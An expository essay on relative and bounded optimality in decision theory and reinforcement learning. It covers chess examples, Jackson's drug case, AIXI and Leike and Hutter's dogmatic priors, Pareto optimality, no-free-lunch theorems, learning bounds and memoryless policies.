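# Relative Optimality for Bounded Agents: How Circumstances, Data and Computation Fix the Best Achievable Policy

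## Agents, policies and the idea of a best policy

An option is relatively optimal if it is the best one available within some stated limits. The idea is used in decision theory, economics and the study of learning machines. It is useful because no actual agent can usually do what would be best for an agent with unlimited knowledge, memory and time, so falling short of that standard is only weak evidence that an agent could have done better.

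Suppose that a grandmaster and a beginner each face the same chess position, against the same club player, with five minutes left on the clock. Chess is a finite game with no hidden information, so the position has a definite result under perfect play. Suppose that result is a win, and the only winning move is a knight sacrifice that works only if about eight exact moves follow. The sacrifice is then the best move for both players, whatever their skill. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, called behaviour substantively rational when it suits the actor's goals within the limits that the situation imposes. Under this definition, the only thing about the actor that matters is their goals, and both players here have the same goal.

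The best way to look for the move, however, depends on the player. The grandmaster should probably calculate the forcing lines to the end. A beginner who tries this will lose track of the position around the third move or run out of time, and would do better to check that none of their pieces can be taken for free and then play something solid. Simon used the term procedural rationality for behaviour that results from "appropriate deliberation", and he observed that chess books, apart from their catalogues of openings, consist of procedural advice about which features of a position to notice and which moves to examine. In the studies he reviewed, even experts seldom looked at as many as 100 branches before moving. In *The game of chess*, Simon and Schaeffer (1992) described the problem as how to use limited computation well. A player can examine a few variations deeply or many briefly, and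 neither comes close to covering the whole game.

### The terms and their notation

Most of the vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act from rewards. An agent is anything that receives observations and takes actions, whether a person or a program. The environment is whatever produces the agent's observations and rewards in response to its actions; for the beginner it includes the board, the clock and the opponent. A history is the record so far, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, where each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed. In nearly the same symbols, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment as a function e(o | h, a), the probability of observation o after history h and action a.

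A policy, written π(a | h), is a rule that gives an action a, or a probability for each action, for every history h. A complete policy for playing chess under a clock specifies what to do in each position at each reading of the clock, including positions that will never arise. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the clock to show how easily a description of ideal play goes wrong. A program that searches the game tree to the end would eventually find the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so its actual policy is to do nothing until it loses on time.

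The value of a policy is the expected total or average reward that it earns, V(π, e). In chess the reward can be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, paid at the end. An agent, or its designer, often does not know which environment it will meet. The value is then an average over a set E of possible environments, each with a weight w(e), as in Russell and Subramanian's definition:

V(π, E) = Σ w(e) V(π, e), summed over the environments e in E.

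The prior consists of the weights that hold before any data arrive. A policy class, Π, is the set of policies from which someone seeks the best. An example is "all policies that a person can memorise in a month", though this is vague.

Regret is the shortfall in reward against a named comparison policy π′:

Regret(π; π′, e) = V(π′, e) − V(π, e).

The size of an agent's regret depends on the policy it is compared with. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) defines regret against any chosen reference policy, and also against the best average reward that any policy attains. The second comparison is more demanding, and it can be of little use in a complicated environment, where even assessing a near-optimal policy may take arbitrarily long.

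A learning algorithm A is a procedure that turns data into a policy and keeps revising that policy if more data arrive. The resulting policy is π = A(D) for a fixed data set D, and πₜ = A(hₜ) at time t for a growing history hₜ.

### Judging an action, a policy and a learning algorithm

People apply the word "optimal" to actions, to policies and to procedures that produce policies, and the same agent can be optimal in one of these senses but not in another.

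The value of an action depends on what the agent does next. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses the standard notation, in which Q is the expected reward when an agent takes an action and then follows a given policy π, and Q⋆ is the highest value of Q over all policies. The following invented scores for the chess position show the difference.

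| Who plays the rest of the game | Expected score after the sacrifice | Expected score after a quiet move |
|---|---|---|
| A flawless player | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The grandmaster | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| The beginner | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The claim that the best move is the same for both players refers to Q⋆, the top row. But if the beginner has to play the remaining moves himself, the quiet move is worth twice as much as the sacrifice.

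Something similar happens with real chess engines. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes games in which each side had a strong engine and a weak one that could not consult each other, and a fair coin decided before every move which of them would play. The weak engine imitated amateurs at roughly the 20th percentile of an online chess site. One of the strong engines chose its moves by averaging over who might make the next two. Its team took 66.5% of the points against a team with the same weak partner and Leela, an open-source counterpart of DeepMind's self-taught program AlphaZero. In ordinary chess, that engine took only 14% of the points against Leela. It was clearly the weaker player, but its moves were better for a partner who might not find the follow-up. The paper also mentions the everyday case of players who adopt an engine's recommendation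 and then cannot continue from it.

The best policy also depends on the opponent's likely mistakes, because the opponent is part of the environment. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) includes a grandmaster's comment on a move AlphaZero proposed for Black that forced a draw. Other moves also drew with correct play, and AlphaZero rated them equally, but they gave White chances to go wrong at no risk to Black. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". The two assessments are consistent because the moves are equally good only against a perfect opponent, and a human may make mistakes.

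A policy specifies an action for every history, and a single number measures its value across all of them. If every policy is available, judging a policy is nearly the same as judging its individual actions. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls a policy optimal only if it attains the highest possible value after every history, and every environment has such a policy, even among those that never randomise. A restricted class may not contain one. The policy with the highest overall value in the class may still choose badly in many situations. For example, the rule "Never give up a piece unless you can see mate" may make a chess beginner miss a good knight sacrifice, but it could well be the best rule he is able to follow over his next hundred games.

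Supervised learning, where a program learns to predict outcomes from labelled examples, has the same structure. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) contrasts a predictor that makes the best prediction separately at each point with the hypothesis that has the lowest average loss within a given hypothesis space. The space may not contain the pointwise predictor, in which case the best hypothesis in the space makes worse predictions than the pointwise predictor at some points.

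Performance in one environment is a poor test of a learning algorithm. O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that an algorithm that learns nothing can have zero regret in any single environment by always outputting the policy that happens to be optimal there. Their example has two environments. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in both. Action 2 gives 2 in the good environment and −2 in the bad one, and the remaining actions give slightly less than 1, so they are never the best choice. Over ten rounds, an agent that always takes action 1 has a regret of 10 in the good environment and 0 in the bad one, while an agent that always takes action 2 has a regret of 0 and 30. An agent that tries action 2 once and then keeps taking whichever action is better has a regret of 0 and 3. This agent only matches the best fixed action in the good environment and does worse than it in the bad one, so it has an advantage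 only when the designer does not know which environment the agent will face.

"Try action 2 once, then settle" gives an action for every history, so it is a policy by the definition above, and a separate notion of a learning algorithm may be unnecessary. Abel and colleagues likewise see no real distinction between an agent and a history-based policy. They also prove that any agent's behaviour in an environment can be described, in infinitely many ways, as switching among a set of base policies. The line between policy and learning therefore depends on which policies one takes as the base. For a neural network, the natural choice is to treat each setting of the weights as a base policy and the training method as the rule that moves from one setting to the next. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, similarly divide the agent into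 a learning rule, which uses the whole history to select a policy, and the selected policy, which uses only a summary of the history to pick an action.

The division is still worth keeping because we may want to assess either the trained policy, with learning switched off, or the training procedure, over all the data it might have received. A beginner trained by a sound method can still pick up bad habits if his first ten opponents all fell for the same trap, and a poor method can produce a decent player by luck. Bowling and Elelimy object to treating a finished policy as the goal when learning never stops, since all past experience is then training and all future experience is the test.

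### The general form

One formula covers most of what follows:

π⋆ ∈ argmax { V(π, E | h) : π ∈ Π }.

π⋆ is a policy in the permitted set Π such that no other policy in Π has a higher value over the environments E, given the history h. Several policies may tie for best, as with AlphaZero's drawing moves. An infinite set may have no best policy, only policies whose values come ever closer to an upper bound. The same definition applies to actions and learning algorithms if the permitted set contains moves or algorithms instead of policies. The value is then that of the move together with its continuation, or of the policies the algorithm produces.

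Absolute and relative optimality differ in only two places in this formula, one of which is the permitted set Π. Under absolute optimality, Π contains every policy, including any that no real agent could carry out, while relative optimality restricts Π to the policies that the stated limits allow. In the chess example, the highest value is 1.0 over all policies, 0.9 over those the grandmaster can manage, and 0.4 over the beginner's, if he really has only the two approaches in the table. When the beginner plays the quiet move, his regret is 0.6 relative to flawless play and zero relative to the best he could have done. Russell and Subramanian define the same two kinds of optimality for machines. The first takes a maximum over all agent functions (their term for policies), and the second takes a maximum over the programs that a given machine can run. They call a program that attains the second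 maximum bounded-optimal. The same program may yield quite different policies on a fast machine and a slow one, just as the instruction "calculate to the end" does when two different players follow it.

The best policy also depends on what the value is conditioned on. If the true environment is known, as it is to someone who knows the rules and odds of blackjack, the best policy is the one with the highest expected reward in that environment. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* defines it this way. If the environment is unknown, the value has to be an average over candidate environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls a policy Bayes-optimal when it maximises expected reward under a prior, updated on the history so far.

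Shrinking the set of permitted policies can only lower the best value or leave it unchanged, and it never changes the order of the policies that remain. Changing the weights on the environments can reverse that order. For example, a policy of setting traps might score 0.3 against careful opponents and 0.9 against careless ones, while a sound policy scores 0.5 and 0.6. If 70% of opponents are careful, the sound policy is better, by 0.53 to 0.48. If only 40% are careful, the trap-setting policy is better, by 0.66 to 0.56.

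The formula does not require the agent to do the maximising, so a beginner who has never heard of expected value can still follow the best policy open to him. Abel and colleagues describe the maximisation as the problem of an agent designer who picks from the available agents, and Russell and Subramanian also place the measure of performance outside the agent. This makes it natural to count facts about the agent among the limits on what it can do. In his earlier *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon observed that an organism's top speed limits what it can do, and suggested that limits on its capacity to compute may enter the definition of rational choice in the same way. Experiments are needed to find out how close people come to the best use of that capacity.

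Six things in the formula can vary. The circumstances determine which environments belong in E, and the prior sets their weights. The evidence is the history h. The class is the set Π, which computation narrows further to policies that some program can produce in time on the available machine. The amount of data limits what a learning algorithm can learn from before its policy is evaluated.

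## Best given the facts, the evidence or a prior

Unlimited computing power would not tell an agent which environments to optimise over or how to weight them. A case published by the philosopher Frank Jackson in 1991 illustrates this. Jill, a doctor, is treating John for a minor skin complaint and can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is lethal, but Jill has no way to tell which is which. Thinking faster would not help her, because she lacks information.

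Suppose a complete cure is worth 1, the relief from drug A 0.9, and death 0, and that A always works (in Jackson's version it is only very likely to). The last row of the table adds a free test that correctly identifies the cure 95% of the time, whichever drug that is.

| Jill's choice | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
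| Give B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Run the test and give the drug it picks | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Given the facts, the best drug is either B or C, and certainly not A. Given Jill's evidence, which makes B and C equally likely to be the cure, the best drug is A. Both verdicts are absolute in the sense defined earlier, because neither excludes any policy as too hard to carry out. They differ only in the set E, which contains just the true environment in the first case and two environments, each weighted ½, in the second.

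Jill should clearly prescribe drug A, even though it has no chance of being the best drug and B and C each have a 50% chance. The rule that she should do whatever is most likely to be best given the facts therefore fails to connect the two verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* takes the refutation of this rule to be the main point of Jackson's case.

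The test reverses the second verdict. If the result points to B, B is worth 0.95 and A only 0.9, so Jill should prescribe B, although nothing about the drugs has changed. Over many such patients she would kill one in twenty, even though she made the best choice her evidence allowed each time.

How accurate the test has to be depends on how bad death is compared with an uncured rash. On a scale where death is 0 and a cure is 1, following a test that is right with probability p is worth p, so Jill should follow it only if p is greater than the value of A. The encyclopedia uses utilities of 100 for a cure, 90 for partial relief and −100 for death. A is then worth 0.95, so Jill should be indifferent between A and following the 95% test. If death counts as −10,000, the test has to be right more than 99.9% of the time, which is probably closer to what a real doctor would demand for a skin complaint.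 This assumes that Jill should maximise expected value. A doctor who ranked options by their worst outcome would choose A unless the test were perfect.

### Whether "ought" follows the facts or the evidence

Philosophers disagree about which of these verdicts tells Jill what she ought to do. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses the name objectivism for G. E. Moore's view that what a person ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not the person can know them. Perspectivists, such as H. A. Prichard and W. D. Ross, think it depends on what the person believes or has evidence for. Kiesewetter defends the evidence-based version because the belief-based one seems to let people escape a duty by not believing an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it.

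The best argument for perspectivism is that people need an "ought" they can use when deciding. Objectivists usually say that Jill would be blameworthy if she gave B or C, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter replies that this leaves her with nothing to guide her decision. She can't act on her best guess about what she objectively ought to do, because she knows that it isn't giving A, and if she is an objectivist she should conclude that she ought not to give A. Most philosophers think it is irrational not to intend what you believe you ought to do, so if she is rational she will rule out A and take a 50% risk of killing John. Philip Fox argues more generally that if objectivism were true, no normative theory could ever correctly guide an action, but that theories sometimes do.

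An objectivist could answer that the recklessness of an act is one of the facts. If doctors have a duty not to gamble with their patients' lives, and this duty outweighs the duty to give the most effective drug, then Jill objectively ought to give A. Kiesewetter doubts that it makes sense to weigh facts about the drugs against facts about what Jill knows of them. The answer also concedes a good deal, since what Jill ought to do would change with her evidence even if the drugs stayed the same.

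The best argument for objectivism comes from advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This is the only good advice she could give. But if "ought" depends on the evidence Jill has at that moment, what the colleague says is false. Jill would also naturally reply that she was wrong to think she ought to give A. It is hard to see why she should take anything back if she had been right until her colleague spoke.

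Kiesewetter's solution is to count the evidence the agent has when the time comes to act. By then Jill will have heard her colleague, so the advice is true when the colleague gives it. Likewise, if Jill can run the test before prescribing, she should say now that she does not yet know which drug she ought to give, rather than "I ought to give A."

This solution has awkward consequences, which Kiesewetter accepts. If the colleague is out of earshot, or Jill has good reason to distrust her, then Jill ought to give A even though the colleague knows that C would cure John. A bystander who also knew this but kept it to himself could truthfully tell Jill that she ought to give A. Kiesewetter thinks the remark sounds wrong because it implies that the speaker has no better information to share. The dispute is still open, and Graham tentatively defends objectivism in *Subjective versus Objective Moral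 Wrongness* (2021).

Others accept both "oughts". *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) suggests that the objective "ought" picks out the decision an ideal observer would hope for, while the rational "ought" picks out the sensible decision given the evidence, and that only a departure from the rational "ought" indicates a failure in the agent. Kiesewetter objects that an agent deciding what to do needs a single answer. This seems right for Jill, but someone assessing her from outside can use both standards. The gap between 1 and 0.9 measures how much John loses because of her ignorance, and she is at fault only if she falls short of 0.9.

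### The same evidence with different priors

The best choice given the evidence also depends on how probable the possibilities were beforehand. Suppose a second doctor starts out 80% confident that C is the cure. Before any test, he agrees with Jill that A is best, because its expected value is 0.9 and C's is 0.8. When the test result favors B, Jill's probability that B is the cure rises from 50% to 95%, and she prescribes it. His rises from 20% to about 83%, which is below the 90% needed to prefer B, so he still prescribes A. Each choice is Bayes-optimal under that doctor's prior.

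More data would settle this disagreement. If a second, independent test also points to B, his probability rises to about 99% and he prescribes B as well.

A third doctor has a prior that data may never correct, even if it is completely wrong. She expects a long line of similar patients and thinks there is a 20% chance that ordering the test would get the clinic closed permanently, giving every later patient a value of 0. Even if the test revealed the cure with certainty, ordering it would be worth at most 0.8 per patient, so she gives everyone drug A. The patients improve, as she expected, but their recovery is no evidence about whether ordering the test would get the clinic closed.

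### AIXI and the universal prior

A natural response is to look for a prior that does not depend on anyone's opinions. The best-known attempt for agents is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal over all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate.

Its prior favours simple environments. The starting point is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Choosing one, the reference machine, is a bit like choosing a programming language. The complexity K(e) of an environment e is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on the reference machine, and its weight is

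w(e) = 2^(−K(e)).

An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. The weighted average of all these environments, written ξ, works like a single environment, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise the value V(π, ξ). No program can compute this policy exactly, although Hutter also defined a time-bounded version. AIXI is an example of absolute optimality with a prior that looks neutral.

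However, the prior depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first gets a compiler, a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. A predictor that uses the universal prior on a computable sequence of zeros and ones makes at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes. A bad choice of machine can therefore add only a limited number of mistakes, even over an infinite sequence. The bound is less useful for short sequences, since a bound of 1,000 mistakes allows every one of the first 500 predictions to be wrong.

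### A prior that prevents its own correction

Agents have no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a suitable choice of universal prior, which they call a dogmatic prior, makes AIXI follow almost any computable policy, however bad. In their setting, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less, so values also lie between 0 and 1.

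The construction starts with any computable policy π, such as "always press the left button". Next comes an environment ν that behaves exactly like the mixture ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first deviation, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. For a small positive number ε, the new prior corresponds to the mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This still counts as a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps some positive weight. (The weights may add up to less than 1.)

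ν and ξ assign the same probability to everything the agent observes as long as it follows π. These observations therefore leave the probability of ν at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.1, these are about 91% and 9%.

If the agent takes a different action, it has a 91% chance of getting no reward from then on and a 9% chance of getting whatever ξ predicts, which is at most 1. The expected value of deviating is therefore at most 0.09. If following π has an expected value of 0.2, then it is the only optimal action, even if some alternative has a value of 0.99 under ξ. In general, AIXI with this prior follows π as long as the expected value of π is above ε.

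A single deviation that earned any reward would rule out ν completely, but the agent, like the doctor who never orders the test, has no reason to try one. Earlier results had shown that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but in general it does not learn the value of actions it never takes. A pure predictor does not have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, and each mistake counts against the hypotheses that led to it.

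An agent can fail even at a prediction task when its predictions are actions with long-term consequences. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If a policy π gets every third bit right, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to an average reward of about one third, which is worse than random guessing. If AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at the task, because the prospect of later punishment cannot affect its choice.

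A prior built around one arbitrary policy can fairly be called contrived, and the theorem shows only that bad priors exist, not how common they are. But a dogmatic machine need not be very different from an ordinary one, at least when measured by the length of the compilers between them. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, which is seven bits when ε is 0.01. In pure prediction, a seven-bit difference would add only a few mistakes to the bound, but here it is enough to fix the agent's behaviour. The compiler in the other direction has to describe π and ε, so it is also fairly short when they are simple.

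They also describe a second bad prior, for an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps. Its reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as a mask and uses them to scramble the agent's actions before passing them on. Since all masks are equally likely, the agent's actions don't affect what it can expect to observe, and every policy is optimal. This prior is easier to dismiss because the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the construction fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

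### What this does to measures of intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In the notation used here, the score is V(π, ξ). AIXI has the highest possible score if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

AIXI can score almost as badly as possible if it and the measure use different machines. Leike and Hutter show that for any fixed version of the measure, some AIXI with a dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any fixed AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score of almost 0 and gives other policies almost 1. This version puts nearly all its weight on an environment that gives reward 0 forever after AIXI's first action and reward 1 forever after any other first action. Any computable policy, even one that does nothing,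 can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version of the measure.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of machine. This is a substantial concession, since Hutter invented AIXI. The relativity comes entirely from the weights on the environments, because AIXI takes the best of all policies, with no restriction on the policy class or on computation.

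### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality does not require a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal over a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that every Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal if the prior gives each environment some positive weight. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, its weighted average performance would be higher than that of the Bayes-optimal policy, but the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average by definition.

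In Jill's case the criterion rules out some policies. Without the test, giving A, giving B and giving C are all Pareto optimal, because each scores higher than each of the others in at least one environment. Tossing a coin between B and C is not, because it scores 0.5 in both environments, while A scores 0.9. Once the test is available, giving A is no longer Pareto optimal either, because following the test scores 0.95 in both environments. But suppose we add a third environment, in which ordering the test closes the clinic before John gets any treatment and drug A works as usual. Giving A is then Pareto optimal again, because following the test scores 0 in that environment.

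Leike and Hutter's theorem extends this to every policy. The set of all computable environments is so large that any rival that does better than a policy π in one environment does worse in another. Such a rival must act differently from π after some history. There is an environment that first reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse than π in this environment, so it does not do at least as well as π in every environment. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

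AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so are the policy that always does nothing and the policy that minimises the reward AIXI tries to maximise. In this setting the criterion rules out nothing. The defending environments are also quite simple, with only finitely many states, so much smaller sets of environments lead to the same result. (The no-free-lunch theorems make a related point about learning algorithms.)

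*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* also proves a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, which limits how much a rival policy can gain in some environments relative to what it loses in others. If a rival loses 0.1 in only one environment, of weight 1/8, it can gain at most 0.8 in an environment of weight 1/64. This criterion does exclude some policies, but it again depends on the prior, because the weights determine how large a gain a given loss allows. Over all computable environments, balanced Pareto optimality amounts to having the highest score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

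### Better machines, smaller classes and more exploration

One response to these results is to look for a natural reference machine that excludes the bad priors. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from the probabilities with which universal machines simulate each other, but the stable distribution he was looking for does not exist. One could instead require the machine to have short compilers to and from some standard machine, but Leike and Hutter point out that somebody then has to choose the standard machine.

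Restricting the environments works better. Hutter calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible in every one of them as its lifetime grows. He proved that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. The class of all computable environments has no self-optimizing policy. It contains an environment where the agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it presses the left button first and 0 forever if it presses the right button first, and another with the rewards swapped, and no policy can do well in both.

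By contrast, the condition holds for ergodic Markov decision processes, where the current state contains everything relevant about the past and no mistake permanently cuts the agent off from any part of the environment. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as if it had known the environment from the start, so a dogmatic prior has no lasting effect. However, this guarantee assumes that the world is an ergodic Markov decision process, which may well be false.

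The other main reply keeps the large class and changes the agent. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that values early rewards more than later ones has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough, and its beliefs about whatever it does not explore still come from the prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, from 2013, adds periods of deliberate exploration. In every computable environment, and for any reference machine, the average gap between its value and the best value still attainable goes to zero over time. This property is called weak asymptotic optimality, and AIXI lacks it. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero, without averaging. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic policy (one that never randomises) can achieve this over all computable environments.

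Leike and Hutter doubt that the weaker criterion is a good one. It compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position, so an agent that falls into a trap where every policy earns almost nothing satisfies the criterion from then on. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, which matters a great deal if some mistakes are irreversible. Leike and Hutter leave open what a good criterion for general agents would be.

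Leike's thesis of the following year, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a similar guarantee for Thompson sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the dogmatic example with ε at 0.1, it would draw something other than ν about one time in eleven. It would eventually press the right button, and any reward would show that ν was false. The thesis proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value still attainable goes to zero. Like the criterion that BayesExp satisfies, this one measures the gap from the agent's current situation, so it does not count value lost by falling into a trap earlier.

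## Best within a class of policies, learned from limited data

Leike and Hutter's theorem that every policy is Pareto optimal has an older counterpart for learning algorithms. In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning, which Wolpert took to show that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the idea with someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier mornings. Three mornings allow eight possible histories. There are 128 possible algorithms, because an algorithm must give one of two predictions for each of the seven records it might face. Each algorithm makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight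 histories are equally probable, every algorithm has an expected error rate of ½, so predicting that the oatmeal will stay the same is no better than predicting that it will change.

The theorems also cover classification. Suppose each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, and the learner has tasted six. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, which gives four combinations. Any pair of predictions is completely right in one combination, half right in two and completely wrong in one. Wolpert concluded that cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on data kept aside for testing, has no more formal justification than anti-cross-validation, which chooses the method that does worst.

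These averages depend on giving every history the same weight, which makes each morning an independent toss of a fair coin. Earlier mornings then carry no information about the next one. Rao and colleagues pointed out in 1995 that learning is impossible in such a universe, so all algorithms do equally well there. If each bowl instead has an 80% chance of being like the one before, then over three mornings an algorithm that predicts more of the same has an expected error rate of 30%, and one that predicts a change has a rate of 70%.

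Wolpert answered that anyone who prefers other weights has to justify them, and that as many sets of weights favour one algorithm as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified equal weights either, and they doubt that assigning objective probabilities to whole learning situations makes sense. Their reply defeats the claim of equivalence but does not provide better weights.

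A weaker result, which needs no weights, is that every algorithm whose only input is data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. Gordon Belot has also shown that in certain prediction problems, for every algorithm there is another that succeeds in all the same situations and in additional ones, so some algorithms are strictly better than others but none is best.

### Justification relative to a model

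Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the weaker result is less threatening than it looks, because many standard algorithms need a model as well as data. A model here is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. One can ask whether such an algorithm makes good use of the model it is given, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is good regardless of the model.

Take empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule in a class F that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. If F is finite and the n examples are independent draws from a single source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

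√(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of rules. With 1,000 rules and 100 examples, the bound is 19 percentage points. With 1,000 examples it falls to 6 points, and raising the number of rules to a million brings it back up only to 8. The opposite algorithm, which picks the rule with the most mistakes, approaches the worst rule in F at the same rate. So there is a clear sense in which one algorithm is better than the other, whatever the source of the data.

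The guarantee limits only how much worse the learned rule is than the best rule in F. If the best rule is wrong 45% of the time, an algorithm can satisfy the bound and still be nearly useless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of F still needs to be justified, and that attempts to justify it lead back to the general problem of induction.

A learner cannot avoid choosing a class by including every possible rule. For infinite classes, the bound replaces ln|F| with another measure of complexity, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Classes of infinite VC dimension are not learnable in this sense (*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, 2023). Even a learner with a perfect memory and an infinitely fast computer would need to restrict the class, or weight its members, because its data are finite.

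A predictor is a policy whose actions are predictions, and F is its policy class. The best member of the class is

f_F ∈ argmin { L(f) : f ∈ F },

where L(f) is the expected loss on new cases. The problem is realizable if F contains the true rule. In agnostic learning, the learner does not assume this and tries only to come close to f_F. The usual requirement is that for any ε and δ greater than zero, and given enough examples, the loss of the learned rule exceeds L(f_F) by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever process generates the examples. Empirical risk minimisation on a finite class meets this requirement.

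### A curve and its best straight line

If the true rule is outside the class, the best member of the class can change even though the true rule stays the same. Suppose the rule is y = x², with no noise, and the learner may use only straight lines, with mean squared error as the loss. The best line passes through the means of x and y, and its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x.

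If the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the means of x and x² are 1/2 and 1/3, and the covariance of x and x² and the variance of x are both 1/12. The slope is therefore 1, and the best line is x − 1/6. If the inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, the means are 3/2 and 7/3. The covariance rises to 1/4 while the variance stays at 1/12, so the slope is 3 and the best line is 3x − 13/6.

| Line | Mean squared error, inputs from 0 to 1 | Mean squared error, inputs from 1 to 2 |
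|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | 0.006 | 1.339 |
| 3x − 13/6 | 1.339 | 0.006 |
| 2x − 2/3 | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Each of the first two lines has 241 times as much error on the other's interval as on its own. The third is the best line for inputs spread evenly from 0 to 2, but on either half it has much more error than the best line for that half. Which straight line best describes y = x² therefore depends on where the inputs come from.

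This dependence comes entirely from the restriction to straight lines. If the learner can also use parabolas, the problem is realizable and x² is the best member of the class on every interval. The best line also makes mistakes that nobody who knew the rule would make. For inputs from 0 to 1, it predicts −1/6 at x = 0, although no real number has a negative square. Any line that corrects this mistake has a larger average error.

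### Acting without memory

The same thing happens with policies that act over time. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed that an agent that cannot fully observe its state should also search over policies that choose actions at random. They motivated this with an environment with two states and two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that gives R is different in each state, but the two states look the same to the agent.

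A memoryless policy chooses an action from the current observation alone. There is only one observation here, so the policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the first action. If p is 1, the agent earns R at most once and then loses R at every step, because it keeps repeating an action that has stopped working. For other values of p, the agent spends a fraction p of its time in the state where the first action is wrong and 1 − p in the state where it is right. Its long-run average reward per step is −(2p − 1)²R, which falls as the policy favours one action more, because the agent then spends more time in the state where that action fails.

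| Policy | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Always take the same action | −R |
| Take one action 90% of the time | −0.64R |
| Choose by tossing a fair coin | 0 |
| Take the action you did not take last time | R |

Tossing a coin is therefore the best memoryless policy. With one bit of memory, enough to record its last action, the agent can alternate between its two actions. It loses R at most once, at the start, and earns R at every step after that. Its average reward is the same as that of an agent that can see which state it is in.

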